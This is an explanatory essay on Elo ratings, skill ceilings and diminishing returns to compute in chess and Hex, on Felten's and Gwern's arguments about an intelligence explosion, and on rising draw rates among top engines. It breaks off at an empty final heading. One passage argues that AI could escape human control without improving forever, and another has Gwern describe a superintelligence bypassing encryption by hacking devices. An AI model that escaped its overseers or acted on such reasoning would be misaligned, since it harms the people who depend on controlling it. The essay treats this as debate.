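# Gwern on skill ceilings, draws and diminishing returns measured in Elo

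## How Elo ratings measure skill and returns to computing power

Elo ratings measure playing strength. Chess players first used them to rank one another, and they now provide one of the longest records of machines catching up with people and passing them. Each equal step up in rating has required several times more computing power than the step before. Chess, like tic-tac-toe, also has a best possible way to play, so skill at it has a ceiling. These two facts raise the question of whether there are similar limits on how far AI can exceed humans.

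Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist on AI, psychology and statistics, best known for writing on AI scaling, the study of how AI systems improve as they grow. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that diminishing returns to computing power do not keep AI weak. Returns diminish when each further unit of input, such as computing power, adds less output than the one before. Whether returns diminish in a game depends on how one measures output, and Elo ratings are one such measure.

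### The rating formula

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, meaning the average points per game a player should get, counting a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. In its usual modern form the formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

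For a player rated 100 points above the opponent, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, or 64%. Other gaps work out the same way:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Points scored for each point the opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who scores 76% might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or might win 52, draw 48 and lose none, and the Elo formula does not distinguish between these records.

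The Elo formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. People who test chess engines (programs that play chess) have moved it more than once. In the forum thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, one user complained that the CCRL list had dropped by 100 points and the rival CEGT list by 200, although no engine had become weaker. Adam Hair, who helped run the CCRL list, asked how people would react to setting the top engine at 0, so that every other rating would show how far behind it an engine was. A forum member, michiguel, found the idea philosophically sound but objected that a reference point should stay as stable as possible.

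The Elo formula sets no maximum rating. A newcomer who scores 91% of the points in games against the best player in a pool earns a rating about 400 points above that player's, however high that player's rating is.

Ratings also depend on the pool of players. The International Chess Federation rates humans on their games against other humans, while engine lists rate engines on games against other engines, each list with its own hardware and time limits. Hardly any games now connect the two pools. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts the engine Stockfish at 3547, which is 665 points above the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 98%. Stockfish is certainly far stronger than Carlsen, but the exact gap is unreliable because the two ratings are on different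 scales.

### Skill ceilings

A game can have a maximum level of skill even though a rating scale has no upper limit. In tic-tac-toe, anyone can learn to draw against any opponent, so even a supercomputer can do no better than draw against a child who has learned how.

Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. The skill ceiling is the level at which play is perfect, so more skill cannot improve results, and headroom is a player's distance from that ceiling. A careful adult has no headroom in tic-tac-toe. Chess also has a ceiling, since every position has at least one best move, but nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research group AI Impacts put the human range at about 800 to 2882 points and the best engine at 3558, and knew of "no particular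 upper bound to chess performance".

### Felten's argument from linear growth

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to cast doubt on the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will one day grow explosively. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Felten pointed to a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. Hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially over that time, yet the ratings had risen in a nearly straight line.

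If designing machines is like chess in this respect, a machine with exponentially more intelligence would be only linearly better at designing its successor. Felten modeled this as intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it has grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion. Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design behaves this way, though he did not claim to know it, and he held that the burden of proof lay with those who predict a singularity.

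Later measurements support a straight-line relationship between Elo ratings and the logarithm of computing power. Thompson and colleagues gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power they used grew about a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had planned their hardware around a similar figure of 200 points. In the chess data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. This probably overstates hardware's contribution, because algorithms improved over the same decades and a regression cannot easily separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994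 computer.

For programs that search ahead, the line is straight because each extra turn of search multiplies the work by the same factor and adds a roughly constant amount of strength, about 200 Elo points according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). If each side has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means 1,000,000. As chips doubled in power at regular intervals, ratings therefore rose at a regular pace.

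The philosopher David Thorstad has since extended the argument beyond games in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Drawing on Thompson and colleagues, Thorstad finds the same pattern in weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, where computing power grew exponentially but performance improved at best linearly.

### The ExpElo dispute

Some of Felten's readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. As mathematics, the objection holds. Replace each rating R with a strength S = 10^(R/400), and the formula becomes

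E = S_player / (S_player + S_opponent)

This version predicts the same results from the ratio of two strengths instead of the difference between two ratings. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. Felten, replying in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, called the new scale ExpElo. Gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a player's ExpElo by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo.

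Felten accepted that the scales are equivalent, and added that any measure can be converted this way, since exponentiating a linear measure makes it exponential and taking logarithms reverses the change. He thought the question was which measure is most natural for the task. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Another reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we really have only an ordering of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary and its growth rate is no evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", though he thought error rate was a clear natural measure for other tasks, such as image recognition. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he described measuring intelligence numerically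 to support growth claims as "fraught with complexity".

The concession weakens the original argument considerably. Classes of equal width show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that the step from 1400 to 1600 matters as much outside the game as the step from 3400 to 3600. Thorstad answers complaints about the choice of measure by inviting defenders of the singularity to supply one that rises exponentially, and writes that nobody has offered a plausible candidate. For chess, ExpElo is a candidate, and it predicts results exactly as well as Elo does. Thorstad's better reply is to ask what such numbers would mean. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who says that computers became 33 million times more intelligent would have to explain what that intelligence consists of and what it can do.

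Whether returns to computing power diminish depends on the scale used to measure skill. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that if Elo ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, Bradley–Terry strength follows a power law. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, strength multiplies by 10^(242/400), or about 4, so it grows roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish on this scale, since ten times the computing power gives only four times the strength, but much more gently than in Elo, where it adds a fixed 242 points. Squaring the strengths gives another scale that fits the results equally well, but on which returns increase, since ten times the computing power multiplies the squared strength by about sixteen.

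The choice of units also changes the result of Felten's equation. With the 0.6 power in place of the logarithm, intelligence grows roughly as T^2.5 instead of T log T. With a power of exactly 1 it grows exponentially, and with any power above 1 it becomes infinite in a finite time. The chess record therefore cannot show whether returns to intelligence diminish, because the answer depends on the units. These growth rates are not forecasts, since nobody has shown that designing machines resembles playing chess, whichever scale is used.

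### Jones's experiment on Hex

There is no perfect chess player to measure against, so the skill ceiling in chess is also unknown. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) used Hex, a board game that does have a perfect player on small boards. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has no draws, so the expected score is the chance of winning.

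Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, aided by a search through possible future moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. The snapshots for each board then played one another, with 1,024 games per pair and each side moving first in half of them. These games determined the snapshots' relative ratings. Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to 0, so a model rated −300 is 300 points below perfect play. The best models won about half their games against MoHex.

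On every board, extra training compute at first brought no improvement over random play. The best achievable rating then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the board size, until it reached 0, the rating for perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the 9×9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as the 3×3. Even so, a model could learn perfect 9×9 play in under three hours on one graphics card. Random play on that board is about 2,000 points below perfect play, and a several-thousandfold increase in compute was enough to close the gap.

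Elo ratings assume that players line up in a single order of strength. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. To check whether such cycles had distorted the curves, Jones also rated the models using only their games against one top model. The resulting curves were noisier, with a slope nearer 600 points, but had the same shape.

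The Hex slope is about twice the one that Thompson and colleagues found for chess. By the formula, 500 points per tenfold increase is about 150 points per doubling, which gives the side with twice the compute an expected score of 70%. Jones roughly describes this as winning two games in three, and compares it with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many numbers wins exactly two times in three. In the toy game, ExpElo strength is proportional to compute, so returns do not diminish on that scale, while in Elo they look as logarithmic as in chess. Jones says the resemblance to Hex may be a coincidence. The comparison with chess is also loose, because the chess slope comes from six decades of programs by different makers and the Hex slope from one method with varying training budgets. *AlphaZero Neural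 Scaling and Zipf's Law* cites earlier work by Neumann and Gros that found the same kind of straight line in Connect Four and Pentago.

Training compute was also partly interchangeable with compute used during play. With ten times more training, a 9×9 model needed about one-fifteenth of the search to keep the same rating.

A change of units can remove the diminishing returns lower on the curve, but not the flat stretch at the top. A perfect player given more compute gains nothing in either Elo or ExpElo. Felten made the same point about chess, "you can't get better than perfect", and used it to bound how far above an engine a perfect player could be rated. For Hex, Jones fitted the curves with a smooth S-shape and with straight segments that meet at a corner, and the segments fitted as well as the S-shape. Models could keep gaining at close to the full rate until they were nearly perfect,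 so a straight line of past ratings, such as the one for chess, gives little indication of how much room for improvement remains.

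## Gwern's argument that diminishing returns do not keep AI weak

Gwern wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* in reply to people who inferred that AI would be limited because the problems it would face are hard. He revised the essay over several years. Its main target is a pair of blog posts from early 2014, its chess figures date from 2016, and its remarks on Go describe the situation in 2018.

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam wrote the blog posts. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he argued that creating a mind is probably too difficult for AI to improve at a runaway pace, because the difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot exactly simulate a molecule with more than a few electrons.

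Naam illustrated the point by supposing that designing intelligence is an N² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. In the version that Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from a square root, since twice the work yields √2, or about 1.4, times the team's intelligence, which is 70% of the AI's own. Gwern objected that this makes no sense, because the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's updated version avoids this problem by making the successor 40% more intelligent than the AI. The next one gains 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so that together they amount to a single doubling.

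Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a related argument about jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. NASA once employed people to do arithmetic by hand. Computers took over that work, but NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever had human calculators. Theorists have proved that some problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so, he argues, "at least for now" people who can push back the limits of what computers can do "need never fear for lack of work".

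### The five premises

Gwern fills in the missing steps to produce an argument with five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes, the categories into which computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows with size.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
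4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five premises hold, an AI that overtakes humans changes little. The argument then extends this claim from one AI to all AIs together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but considers every premise questionable or false.

The conclusion is stronger than anything Naam or Myhrvold wrote. Naam thought that human-level digital minds would be "a pretty tremendous thing" and denied only that they would rapidly bootstrap themselves to godlike intelligence. Myhrvold expected machines to take over more and more tasks while new work appeared for people. Refuting the five premises shows that AI could matter a great deal, which Naam had already granted, but not that a runaway will happen.

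### Hard problems and faster machines

The first premise relies on results about exact answers to the worst cases. The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most experts doubt that one exists. Even so, people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Logistics companies need only good routes on real maps, so the worst case rarely matters to them. These examples also count against the second premise, to which Gwern gives no separate reply.

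Another way around a hard problem is to change it. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow white lines on the floor. Something similar happened with protein folding, which was Naam's example. Exact physical simulation remains out of reach, but AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that the essay now mentions, predicts the shapes of many proteins by learning from known shapes.

Against the third premise, Gwern points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as how fast a machine runs and how well its programmers wrote the code. Two agents facing the same steep curve can therefore differ enormously in what they achieve. Agents can also acquire more hardware, whereas Naam mostly holds hardware fixed in his calculations.

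How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as n², a machine a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger. If it grows as 2^n, the same machine can only add about 20 to n. The third premise is therefore roughly right for exact solutions to exponentially hard problems. Gwern's reply to it depends on the reply to the first premise, which is that agents seldom need exact solutions.

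Gwern thought that Myhrvold's examples refuted his argument. Chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense as the mathematics that Myhrvold expected to resist computers, and Myhrvold acknowledged that machines already played both at superhuman levels. AIs have since succeeded at mathematics too. In early December, djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Perhaps the most famous of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved in November working with the company's internal models.

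An OpenAI release in October 2026 gives an idea of the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

The theorems that Myhrvold cited still hold, because solving particular open problems does not provide a fast method for every case of a hard problem. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists among the October results a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. For a list of n numbers, it takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for the classic method, so the same amount of computation can now handle a list about 2% longer. Gwern had ranked such improvements as the least useful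 in practice of the ways around complexity. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected the ideas behind them to prove useful eventually.

Myhrvold's prediction about work has held up less well than his theorems. He considered finding better algorithms for hard problems a safe occupation, but an AI found the Subset Sum algorithm. However, we can't infer from the number of solved problems how many mathematicians will lose their jobs, and Myhrvold qualified his prediction with "at least for now."

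### Improvement need not be endless

Gwern's reply to the fourth premise begins with Naam's demand that a singularity reach "escape velocity". Neither I. J. Good nor Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularized the term "singularity", required intelligence to grow forever. Physical limits on computing also make infinite intelligence unlikely. Gwern's main point is that improvement will stop somewhere above human intelligence. AI could escape human control without improving forever, just as a runaway train escapes its operators' control without accelerating to the speed of light.

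The point is sound, since a process can slow down and still end far above where it started. But Gwern states as certain that AI will end up above human level, and the argument gives no way to estimate how far above. A single doubling, as in Naam's updated version, would also leave AI above the people who built the first one.

Naam's ceiling of one doubling comes from giving each generation a limited amount of work to do. Suppose instead that an AI of intelligence I keeps working at a rate of I, and that reaching level I takes I² units of work in total. Then

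d(I²)/dt = I, so dI/dt = 1/2

Intelligence now grows at a constant rate, with neither an explosion nor a ceiling. If the work needed rises exponentially with I, then I grows more slowly, roughly as the logarithm of time, but it still does not stop growing. Gwern makes the same objection in words. He argues that steep difficulty means each unit of computing yields a smaller gain, or equivalently that each gain takes more units, and that this sets a limit only if the budget is fixed. Naam is still right that steep difficulty prevents an explosion in this model.

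Animal brains are Gwern's main example of large consequences despite diminishing returns. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a frog 16 million, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million, a capuchin monkey almost 4 billion and a human 86 billion. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but hardly seems 284 times as intelligent, and a cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse but is not 11 times as good at catching mice. Each additional neuron presumably added less ability than the one before. Humans nevertheless went to the moon and drove countless other species to extinction.

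This comparison has the same weakness as Felten's argument from chess ratings, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Neuron counts are also only a rough guide to intelligence. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, which Gwern attributes to the demands of a huge body. Still, the comparison shows that someone can accept diminishing returns, as Gwern does here, without expecting small effects.

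The essay ends with a parable in which two worms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether a much larger brain would be worth having. The skeptic argues that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so a worm with 1,000 neurons would gain little for the extra food it needed. A week later, builders flatten their compost heap to make room for houses.

### Small advantages and human error

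Small differences in performance can also bring large rewards, especially in competition. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage if its profit margin is only a few percent. Gwern argues that human abilities span a narrow range. For example, people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, yet differences of this size help decide who does leading research or becomes rich.

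Most of these examples are contests, in which the reward depends on rank. Premise 4 is more plausible for tasks without a rival, where a slightly better result may be worth only slightly more. So how much an AI gains from a small advantage depends on how much of its work is competitive.

Board games are contests that allow more precise measurement. Even the best human players constantly make mistakes, so a machine can go from below the human range to above it by improving each move modestly. Gwern quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, which says top grandmasters are usually lucky to match the chess engine Rybka's recommendations on 55% of their moves. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, said of the grandmasters, "I am surprised how far they are from perfection."

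Match rates exaggerate error, because a position can have several equally good moves. Lost winning probability is a better measure, since choosing any of those moves leaves the player's chance of winning unchanged. According to Gwern, a 2021 version of a study of professional Go players found that they lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability per move. If half their moves are the best available, the other half must lose an average of about 2.4 points each.

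Two professional Go players can each lose 1.2 percentage points of win probability per move and stay level, because each gains what the other loses. A player whose opponent errs less falls behind. A game starts at nearly even odds, and each side usually makes about a hundred moves or more. On a rough count, a player who loses one point more per move than the opponent will have lost the entire initial 50% chance of winning after 50 moves.

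Professional Go players also still had much room to improve after decades of effort. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used the Go engine KataGo to estimate the quality of professionals' decisions from 1950 to 2021. Quality improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 and strong engines became available. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the study that Gwern cites, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves, especially early in the game.

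The improvement has not closed the gap. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. These studies use engines as judges, so they measure how far humans fall short of an engine. The distance to perfect play could be greater.

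### Compounding, and the match between Carlsen and Komodo

The fifth premise does not account for the way advantages accumulate. If a scientist's output is the product of five abilities, such as motivation and creativity, a 20% improvement in each multiplies the output by about 2.5. Gwern's example is from chess, where Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882 and the top engine in 2016, probably Komodo, was rated 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. Gwern concludes that Komodo would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

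The arithmetic is correct if 0.94 is the chance of winning each game. But 0.94 is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. Many combinations of wins, draws and losses produce that score, and the table shows three, assuming the games are independent.

| Komodo's wins, draws and losses per 100 games | Chance of failing to win the match | Chance of losing the match |
|---|---|---|
| 94, 0, 6 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
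| 91, 6, 3 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 88, 12, 0 | 1 in 40,000 | 0 |

In the last row Komodo never loses a game, so it wins the match unless all five games are draws, which has a probability of 0.12^5. Gwern's conclusion holds in every row, but the exact figure depends on the split between draws and losses, which cannot be determined from the ratings.

A stronger engine widens the gap. With the rating of 3547 that Thompson and colleagues gave for Stockfish in 2022, the expected score against peak Carlsen rises from 94% to 98%, which cuts Carlsen's share of the points by about two-thirds. Stockfish would fail to win about one in 11,000 five-game matches if there were no draws, and about one in 7 million if it never lost a game. These figures are rough, like any comparison of human and engine ratings.

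Komodo's advantage was already large in a single game. Gwern is right that repetition magnifies an advantage, but a slight one becomes decisive only over many repetitions. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a five-game match only 59% of the time and a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

### Copies

Gwern's last reply is that AIs are much easier to copy than human experts are to train. Producing a human Go champion requires selecting from millions of children and training the best for 15 years or more, while anyone with the hardware can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Even if digital minds were no more intelligent than people, billions of them running on cheap machines would transform society.

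This weakens one of Naam's arguments. Naam expected the first AI smarter than a human to be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people who made it possible, and to end up with "good job offers" from organizations like theirs. But an organization that can run one such AI can probably run many.

However, Naam's example of Intel suggests that having many workers is not enough to produce runaway improvement. Tens of thousands of people there used computers to design better computers, yet the time computing power took to double stayed roughly constant. Gwern mentions Naam's comparison with corporations but leaves the criticism of it to another novelist, William Hertling. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared predictions about the singularity to estimates of extraterrestrial life, which multiply several unknown probabilities.

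### Objections from a complexity theorist

In a Reddit discussion of the essay, a commenter who had studied complexity theory accepted that AI could be dangerous but thought Gwern had dismissed complexity too quickly, because some tasks are hard in practice as well as in theory. Working out who would win a Go game from a random position, with perfect play on both sides, might be beyond a computer the size of the galaxy. Predicting chaotic systems, or how the world will react to a political maneuver, might also be impossible.

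Gwern replied that random Go positions do not come up naturally, and that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. The weather is chaotic, but people forecast it as far as they can and plan around the rest. Such tasks therefore matter less in practice, though they are no easier. The commenter had also pointed out that an AI does not need to solve Go to crush human players.

They disagreed more sharply about encryption. The commenter argued that people could use codes that even a superintelligence could not break, which would show that it was not omnipotent. Gwern answered that spies seldom need to break a code, because they can hack the computer at either end or eavesdrop on its keyboard. The commenter replied that people would then know to defend physical access to their devices. Gwern compared this to knowing to buy low and sell high. The mathematics of encryption does limit an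 AI, but people benefit from that limit only if they can secure the devices and everything else around the code.

The commenter also suggested thinking of an AI as a very fast human, since a person with enough time and paper can follow any procedure that a computer can. Gwern asked whether a human is just a very fast chimpanzee. A chimpanzee might learn to follow a computer's rules step by step, but without the right program it would never produce anything important, however long it worked. We can therefore infer little about which ideas a mind will have from the fact that it can, in principle, carry out any procedure.

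Gwern has not refuted two of the commenter's points. The first is that no AI is omnipotent, which Gwern also concludes in the essay. The second is that self-improvement may be slow. If humans took 50 years to build an AI that thought as fast as they did, the AI might need another 100 years to double its own performance, even with much more computing power. Gwern replied that the field was only about 60 years old and was going well, but that does not address how fast an AI could improve itself.

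A Hacker News discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI* raised the separate problem that learning about the world often requires experiments, and a fast computer doesn't get a particle accelerator built any sooner. An AI can simulate Go perfectly and play itself millions of times, but nobody can simulate a human society from the laws of physics. None of Gwern's replies to the five premises removes this delay, because it comes from the time physical work takes rather than from the difficulty of a computation.

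## Why draws rise among top engines and where perfect play may lie

The strongest chess engines now draw almost every game against one another from ordinary starting positions. In *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski played two successive versions of Stockfish against each other for 400 games, and 391 were draws. The older version won seven of the other nine, for a lead of about 4 Elo points, which could easily be luck.

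Several people have used draw rates to estimate how close engines are to perfect play. Gwern does not appear to have written about this. The evidence comes from engine developers, tournament organizers and correspondence chess players.

### Errors and draws

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts conceded the point. If they are right, a player can lose only by making an error that turns a drawn position into a lost one, so fewer errors mean more draws. World championship results fit this explanation. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 75% of the games in Steinitz's 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches.

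Fewer errors also shrink the Elo gap between players of different skill. Suppose one player makes a losing error in 20% of games and the other in 40%, the opponent always punishes such an error, and the game is a draw if both err or neither does. The better player then scores 60%, a gap of 70 Elo points. If both players improve until they err in 1% and 2% of games, the weaker player still errs twice as often, but the better player scores only 50.5%, and the gap falls to about 3 points.

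A high draw rate limits the gap whatever the pattern of errors. If the stronger side never loses and a share d of the games end in draws, it wins the remaining 1 − d. Its expected score is 1 − d/2 and its opponent's is d/2, so the Elo formula gives

largest gap = 400 · log10((2 − d)/d)

Any losses by the stronger side would make the gap smaller.

| Draw rate | Stronger side's score if it never loses | Largest Elo gap |
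|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 72% | 64% | 100 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The 72% row describes a match that Google DeepMind reported in December 2017, in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops tests for cheating at chess, pointed out in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) that this apparent thrashing amounted to only 100 Elo points. Critics said Stockfish was handicapped because it played without its opening book or endgame tables and had too little memory for its 64 processor threads, yet it still drew almost three-quarters of the games.

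Stockfish drew half of its games with Black, so AlphaZero must have won 25 of its 50 games with White but only 3 of its 50 with Black. Those scores correspond to gaps of 191 and 21 Elo points. Moving first gives White a slight advantage, which evidently left Stockfish with less room for error when it played Black.

Stockfish's developers give a similar example in their FAQ. They call 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory, but it corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390.

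According to Regan, the prevalence of draws in chess also helps explain why machines seem to have passed humans by less there than in other games. He noted that AlphaZero's chess rating was less than 700 points above the best humans, while the leads in Go and shogi (Japanese chess) were over 1,500. A chess player can therefore make mistakes far less often than an opponent and still have only a small Elo lead.

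### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players can take days over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Records kept by the American correspondence league CCLA show how draws rose in the finals of its world championship:

| Final | Years | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
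| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The dip in the 32nd final was largely due to one player, who lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Jon Edwards took the title with just two wins, one of them from a clerical error, as Edwards (2023) explained in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and 10 wins in the 33rd final, with all 10 wins resulting from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other 16 players drew all 120 of their games against one another, and the ten who had a win against Dronov shared the title. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and Tani (2026) noted in that year's report that "unfortunately" all were draws.

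Some players now want to change the scoring. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a tournament to test a system that distinguishes between draws when players tie. A win is worth five points, and in a drawn game the player with more material at the end gets three and the opponent one.

These draws do not prove that the players are close to perfect. Many players use the same engines, so if Stockfish misjudges a position, both sides may miss the same winning move. In 2017, for example, Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move in a known opening. Humans and engines had overlooked the move because it seems to lose a piece at a shallow search depth. Edwards thinks such discoveries have become much harder since engines adopted neural networks.

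### Unbalanced openings

When nearly all games are draws, most games don't help testers tell which engine is better. Many testers therefore start games from positions in which one side is ahead. Stefan Pohl, a computer chess enthusiast in Berlin, collects openings from human games that leave White with a clear advantage. Pohl (2021) announced in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that Stockfish's developers had begun using these openings to test every proposed change to the engine. He expected the draw rate in these tests to fall from around 90% to around 50%.

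The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also chooses its openings for this purpose. For the Season 28 final in August 2025, Jeroen Noomen and two helpers had Stockfish and its rival Leela analyze each candidate opening for about 7 to 10 minutes on a powerful computer. According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), they selected 50 lines, most of which the engines rated between 0.90 and 1.10. A rating of about 1.00 means the position is on the edge between a win and a draw. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 47% of games in the previous season's final were draws.

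From a balanced opening, an engine can play several slightly inferior moves and still draw. If the opening is on the edge between a win and a draw, one such move can change the result. To keep the match fair, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colors. The better engine might win with White and draw with Black, taking the pair 1.5 to 0.5.

For example, suppose that the stronger engine wins 60% of its games with White, the weaker one wins 40% of its games with White, and all other games are draws. The stronger engine scores 55%, for a gap of 35 Elo points. In a balanced opening, the same two engines might draw 98% of their games, so the gap would be at most 7 points.

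Too large an advantage also hides differences in skill. If White always wins, every pair of games ends 1–1 and the measured gap is zero, just as it is when every game is a draw. Pohl therefore advises testers to choose a smaller advantage if fewer than 45% of games are draws. As engines improve, more pairs may end 1–1 even from well-chosen openings. Kappe raised this possibility in *UHO Draw Death?* after seeing several games that were effectively over within two or three moves of the opening.

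Even from an ideal opening, if Black never wins, the stronger engine can at best win every game with White and draw every game with Black. That gives it 75% of the points and a lead of 191 Elo points. Two engines with fixed abilities can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 191 points apart, depending on the opening position.

Mixing the two kinds of test distorts rating lists. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, warned in the thread *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that a new top engine would get a much higher rating if it played more games from unbalanced openings. The choice of opening can also affect which changes look like improvements. In a discussion of *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (Matovic, 2024), Pohl quoted a Stockfish maintainer who considered the switch a success but had recently found a case where the two kinds of opening gave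 quite different Elo results.

Fewer draws do not guarantee a clear winner either. In *Stockfish 17*, Uski played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 16.1 from unbalanced openings. Only 209 of the 400 games were draws, but Stockfish 17 won 96 and lost 95. Another forum member measured a 30 Elo lead for Stockfish 17 over 200 games but cautioned that the margin of error was high. In April 2026, Stockfish beat the engine Reckless 59–41 in the TCEC Season 29 final, which forum members discussed in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). That score equals a lead of about 63 Elo on the chosen openings.

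### Estimates from error rates

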